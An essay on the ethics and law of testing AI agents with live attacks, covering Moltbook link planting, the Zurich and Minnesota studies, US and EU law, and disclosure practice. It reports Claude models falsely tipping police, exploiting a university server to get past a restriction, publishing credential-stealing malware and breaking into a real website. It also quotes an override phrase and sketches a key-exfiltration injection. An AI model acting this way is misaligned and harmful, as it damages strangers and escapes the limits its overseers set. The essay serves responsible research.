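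Beneficence means keeping harm low and weighing the remaining risk against the benefit to society, not to the researcher. Reviewers can usefully compare that risk with the risks people already face. For example, live malware might escape a laboratory and infect other computers despite several layers of protection, and a review board should judge that risk against the infections users encounter every day. By the same reasoning, one harmless link adds little danger to a forum where agents already read real attacks. Beneficence also requires a plan for accidents, including a list of people to notify.

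Justice concerns who bears the risk, so researchers should choose subjects for reasons connected to the research question, not because they are convenient. Moltbook's agents are popular subjects largely because strangers can reach them easily, which is a poor reason to test them if the study is about office assistants.

The principle of Respect for Law and Public Interest, which is not in the Belmont Report, requires researchers to find out which laws and contracts apply, be open about their methods and accept responsibility for the consequences. Even if an ethics board waives consent, privacy or trespass law may still require it.

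### Harm from one's own agents

Researchers who run their own agents don't need consent from other owners, but they can still harm strangers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, including US government sites. Anthropic did not attribute these cases to attackers.

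In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description.

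The instructions had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not ruled out forms in general. Claude left the name and contact fields empty, so it may have been following the rule about personal data. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the researchers would not have needed to foresee this mistake.

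Claude sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic said that the incidents had minimal impact and that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that these cases involve real victims and grieving families. The harm was small, but Anthropic took ten weeks to notice a false statement to the police, and a more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time.

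Other cases involved breaking into computers. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's server, so it found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands. Anthropic says most of the behaviour followed this pattern, in which Claude can't complete a task and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This is a problem for live tests, because blocking an agent's usual route may lead it to look for another.

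Some earlier incidents did more damage. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, believing it was in a simulation, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It stole credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it broke into a real website with the same name. An offline replay therefore needs a network that blocks outside traffic, since an invented name won't keep an agent away from real companies.

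Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations by the time it published the October report, and it plans to keep it off until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A researcher testing agents on live attacks needs that access, and so has to rely on containment. At a minimum, the proxy should let agents fetch pages but hold back every form, upload, email and login. It should also check the web addresses that agents request, because an agent can leak a key by adding it to the end of one.

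Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a classifier that flags attempts to probe or escape the test environment. It then blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Researchers who use such a classifier should record what the agent was trying to do, so that they don't count a run the classifier stopped as one where the agent resisted the attack.

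### Zenity's posts on Moltbook

Zenity Labs planted harmless content for other people's agents by posting tracked links on a forum. It defends the campaign as responsible because it asked agents only to visit a page, when it could have asked for something far worse. The researchers used the forum's normal features, and their results showed owners a real danger.

The campaign still fits the Menlo principles badly. The owners had not agreed to it, and Zenity Labs mentions no ethics review or request to Moltbook. The researchers upvoted their own posts, got around the rule against duplicates, and used several accounts although the forum promotes one agent per person. They also published a world map with a point for each visitor's IP address, and they could not withdraw the versions of their posts that other accounts republished.

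A university ethics board might well have treated the campaign as research on people. Under US rules, changing a person's surroundings for research counts as an intervention, and *The Menlo Report* suggests that this could include manipulating the person's computer. A post written to steer someone's agent seems close to that.

The link is the easiest part of Zenity's test to defend, because opening a web page poses little risk and a review board could reasonably have waived the consent requirement. The votes are harder to justify. They misled everyone on the forum about what other accounts valued, and Zenity didn't need them to learn whether agents follow links.

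Asking Moltbook for permission would have been better for the agents' owners and for Zenity's results. The forum might have been able to consent for its users and tell them about the study afterwards. It also had the feed log, which would have shown how many agents fetched the posts and ignored the link. If Moltbook had refused, Zenity could have recruited volunteers who agreed to receive a test post at some point in the next three months. Volunteers may be more careful than other owners, but the researchers would have known every agent's model and permissions.

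Notifying owners would have taken little effort in either case. The linked page could have explained the study and given an address for deletion requests. The notice would have to contain only information, since telling the agent to pass it on would be another injection.

### Covert AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The researchers did not disclose in the comments that AI had written them, although the forum's rules required disclosure. Some accounts posed as people with invented histories, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to estimate the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location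 and politics from that person's earlier posts.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The researchers argued that a realistic test of persuasion needed people who didn't know about it, and that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be. They also said they had read every comment before posting it. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After complaints, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

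The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on copies of discussions from the same forum without posting anything there. A replay like this can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. The Zurich study did measure more than a replay can, but it could have done so without impersonating a rape survivor.

A planted post on Moltbook deceives fewer people because its intended readers are agents. But people also read the forum, and an agent may repeat a false story to its owner. Zenity's invented "agent mesh" project was a mild example.

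### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and all Android phones. Using invented names, they emailed the maintainers a few small patches that appeared to fix one bug but introduced another. They said they would reveal the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, before it could enter the code.

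The researchers had a serious case for testing reviewers without warning. Reviewers who expect a trap behave differently, and no flawed patch from the study entered the Linux kernel. The study also addressed a real danger. In 2024, an engineer discovered that a trusted contributor had planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, compression software that many Linux systems include.

The maintainers objected that the researchers had wasted volunteers' time and experimented on them without permission. The researchers hadn't sought ethics approval beforehand because they thought they were studying a process rather than people, and the university's ethics board later agreed that the study was not human-subjects research. *The Menlo Report* had warned that ethics boards with little computing expertise may wrongly exempt risky studies.

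In April 2021, the same research group sent in more patches from a different project, which looked dubious to the maintainers. One of the kernel's senior maintainers then banned contributions from the whole university. Volunteers rechecked 435 of the university's changes and found that most were sound but 39 still needed fixing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, but the recheck had taken far more of the volunteers' time than the original patches.

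Companies that send their staff fake phishing emails avoid this problem, because a manager approves the test and the staff don't know when it will happen. The Minnesota team could have looked for a senior maintainer willing to approve their test in the same way. Comparing AI code reviewers is easier, because a researcher can create a repository, install several companies' reviewers and submit pull requests that contain injections. The reviews come from real products, and no volunteer has to clean up afterwards.

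No precaution makes it acceptable to plant a working attack where strangers' agents will read it. Suppose a researcher posts an instruction telling agents to send their owners' keys to an address, and deletes every key on arrival. Each owner would still need to replace the key, and a criminal could copy the post and change the address. Researchers could learn just as well whether agents comply by testing volunteers' agents with fake keys.

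### US computer-crime law

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It is also a crime under the Act to intentionally damage a computer by knowingly sending a program, code or command. Victims can also sue, usually if their losses, including the cost of investigating the incident, reach $5,000 within a year.

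In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. Reading public posts and replaying attacks on the researcher's own machines therefore carry little criminal risk. The risk is greater if an agent breaks into a stranger's server. The operator may not have had the intent the law requires, but that defence would be much weaker if it happened again.

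Planted text is difficult to classify legally because the researcher never logs in to the owner's computer, and the agent acts only with permissions its owner gave it. A harmless link is unlikely to count as damage or unauthorised access. But a post that makes agents delete files looks much more like sending a damaging command, and a court might not care that a language model carried it out.

Under Justice Department policy since May 2022, federal prosecutors should not bring charges under the Act over good-faith security research. The research must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, and the researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Under the same policy, breaking a website's terms, for example by using a pseudonym where the site bans them, isn't enough by itself for a charge.

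The policy gives limited protection because it is not a law, state prosecutors don't have to follow it, and companies can still sue. It also covers only security flaws. An agent that leaks a key after reading a forum post clearly has one, but a chatbot that repeats a false ranking of journalists may not, so a comparison that uses false pages has a weaker claim to protection than one that uses injections. Copyright law has a similar gap. It lets security researchers bypass some digital locks, but in 2024 US officials refused a similar exemption for research into bias and other faults in generative AI.

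### Logged addresses and platform terms

A tracked link also raises questions of privacy law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Breyer* (2016) that even an IP address that changes can be personal data, if the website's operator has a legal way to find out who was using it. Many OpenClaw agents run on their owners' machines, so an address may identify a household. By Zenity Labs' figures, 146 of the addresses were in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Spain. EU law can also apply to organisations elsewhere that monitor people's behaviour in the EU, though it is debatable whether recording one visit counts as monitoring.

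Researchers can avoid most of the problem by not keeping visitors' IP addresses. To count visitors by country, a server can look up each address's country, replace the address with a code and discard the original. If the code is an ordinary hash, the output of a one-way scrambling function, anyone with the list of codes could hash all of the about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for matches. Researchers can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation and deleting the key when the study ends.

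Breaking a platform's terms is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime, but it can still be expensive. In 2022, a US appeals court found that the data company hiQ had probably not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms.

AI providers' terms of service also apply to these tests. Replaying real attacks against a provider's model may look like misuse, and the provider could suspend the researcher's account halfway through a comparison. Researchers should therefore ask each provider for permission in advance, without revealing which attacks they will use.

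### Safe harbours for AI research

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research on their AI systems as authorised and to make limited exceptions to their terms.

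A company can make such a promise only for systems it controls. Permission from OpenAI to test its models would not cover planting posts on Moltbook or experimenting on the laptop of someone who runs OpenClaw with an OpenAI model.

Relying on companies' permission can also bias a comparison. A company that expects to do badly has more reason to refuse, so a ranking of those that agreed would leave out the products that most need testing. Researchers should at least publish which companies refused.

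### Data stolen from victims

The uploads from the Nx attack are unusually good evidence of how several companies' agents answered the same request, but they consist of stolen data. GitGuardian found 2,349 different passwords, keys and other secrets in them, about half of which still worked. Although the uploads were on public GitHub pages, *The Menlo Report* cautions that public data may still need an ethics board's review if it identifies people.

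Researchers should warn victims before analysing their data. On August 28, 2025, two days after the first malicious release, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, exposing another 82,901 secrets. GitGuardian sent 482 emails to affected developers, at most ten per repository. Notifying the service that issued a key can be quicker, because the service can cancel the key without waiting for the owner to read an email.

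GitGuardian also added hashes of the stolen secrets to a lookup service. A developer's computer hashes a key before checking it, so the company never receives the key itself. Plain hashing is much safer for keys than for IP addresses, because most keys are long random strings and nobody could try every possibility.

Comparing the agents requires only a few details from the uploads. For each machine, these are the version of the malware, the agents installed, and whether each one complied, refused or failed. A firm that holds the uploads could publish a table of only those details, and other researchers could use it to run the paired test of Claude Code against Gemini CLI. The agents' full replies should stay private, because the file paths in them often include a person's name or employer. Researchers also don't need to check whether a stolen key still works. Checking usually means using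 the key, which could itself be unauthorised access.

### Telling the companies

If a replay shows that an attack still works, the researcher should normally tell the model's provider and the harness's developer before publishing. In ordinary software security, researchers often allow 90 days for a fix. That period doesn't suit prompt injection well, because a company can block one wording within a day but can't remove the underlying weakness with an update. If criminals are already using the attack, a long delay before publishing protects the company's reputation more than its customers.

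In a comparison, every company should receive the same details about an attack at the same time. If Google heard about an attack a week before OpenAI did, Gemini would have an unfair advantage in the next test. It is also better to finish the planned runs before telling the companies, unless owners are losing keys in the meantime.

Researchers sometimes need to protect the organisations that their own agents have harmed. Anthropic notified the government agencies affected by Claude's actions but did not name the organisations in its examples, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check the claim that the impact was minimal. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".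 An outside reviewer could examine the full records in confidence and publish only the conclusions.

### How much of the attack to publish

Other researchers need the attack text to repeat a comparison, but criminals can use it too. Chen and colleagues, who tested 13 models on manipulated search results, therefore released their material at different levels. They had already limited the risk by simulating the search service and putting no false pages on the live web.

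| Access | Material |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, settings, harmless questions, types of attack, overall results, cleaned model answers and the judges' labels |
| On request, under an agreement not to use it on the live web | Attack documents, altered search results and full records of the agents' runs |
| Not released | Copyrighted search results, programs that could run an attack, and instructions for pushing pages up the search rankings |

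Anyone can recalculate the success rates from the public labels, but only people who sign the agreement can rerun the original attacks. Signatories could still leak the attacks, and whoever decides who gets access may favour researchers at well-known institutions over equally capable amateurs.

Whether to publish a captured attack should depend on how much it would teach attackers. Printing "Ignore previous instructions" makes no difference because the phrase is already on thousands of web pages. A story that works on several companies' agents and gets past their filters should stay restricted, at least until the companies have had time to respond. Researchers can still publish a hash of the restricted text so that anyone who later obtains a copy can check that it matches.

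Publishing an attack can also expose more agents to it, because an agent that summarises the paper for its owner will read the injection. Putting the attack text in a password-protected archive and breaking any live web addresses reduces that risk. The archive also helps keep the text out of future models' training data, where it could make the results of a later replay misleading.
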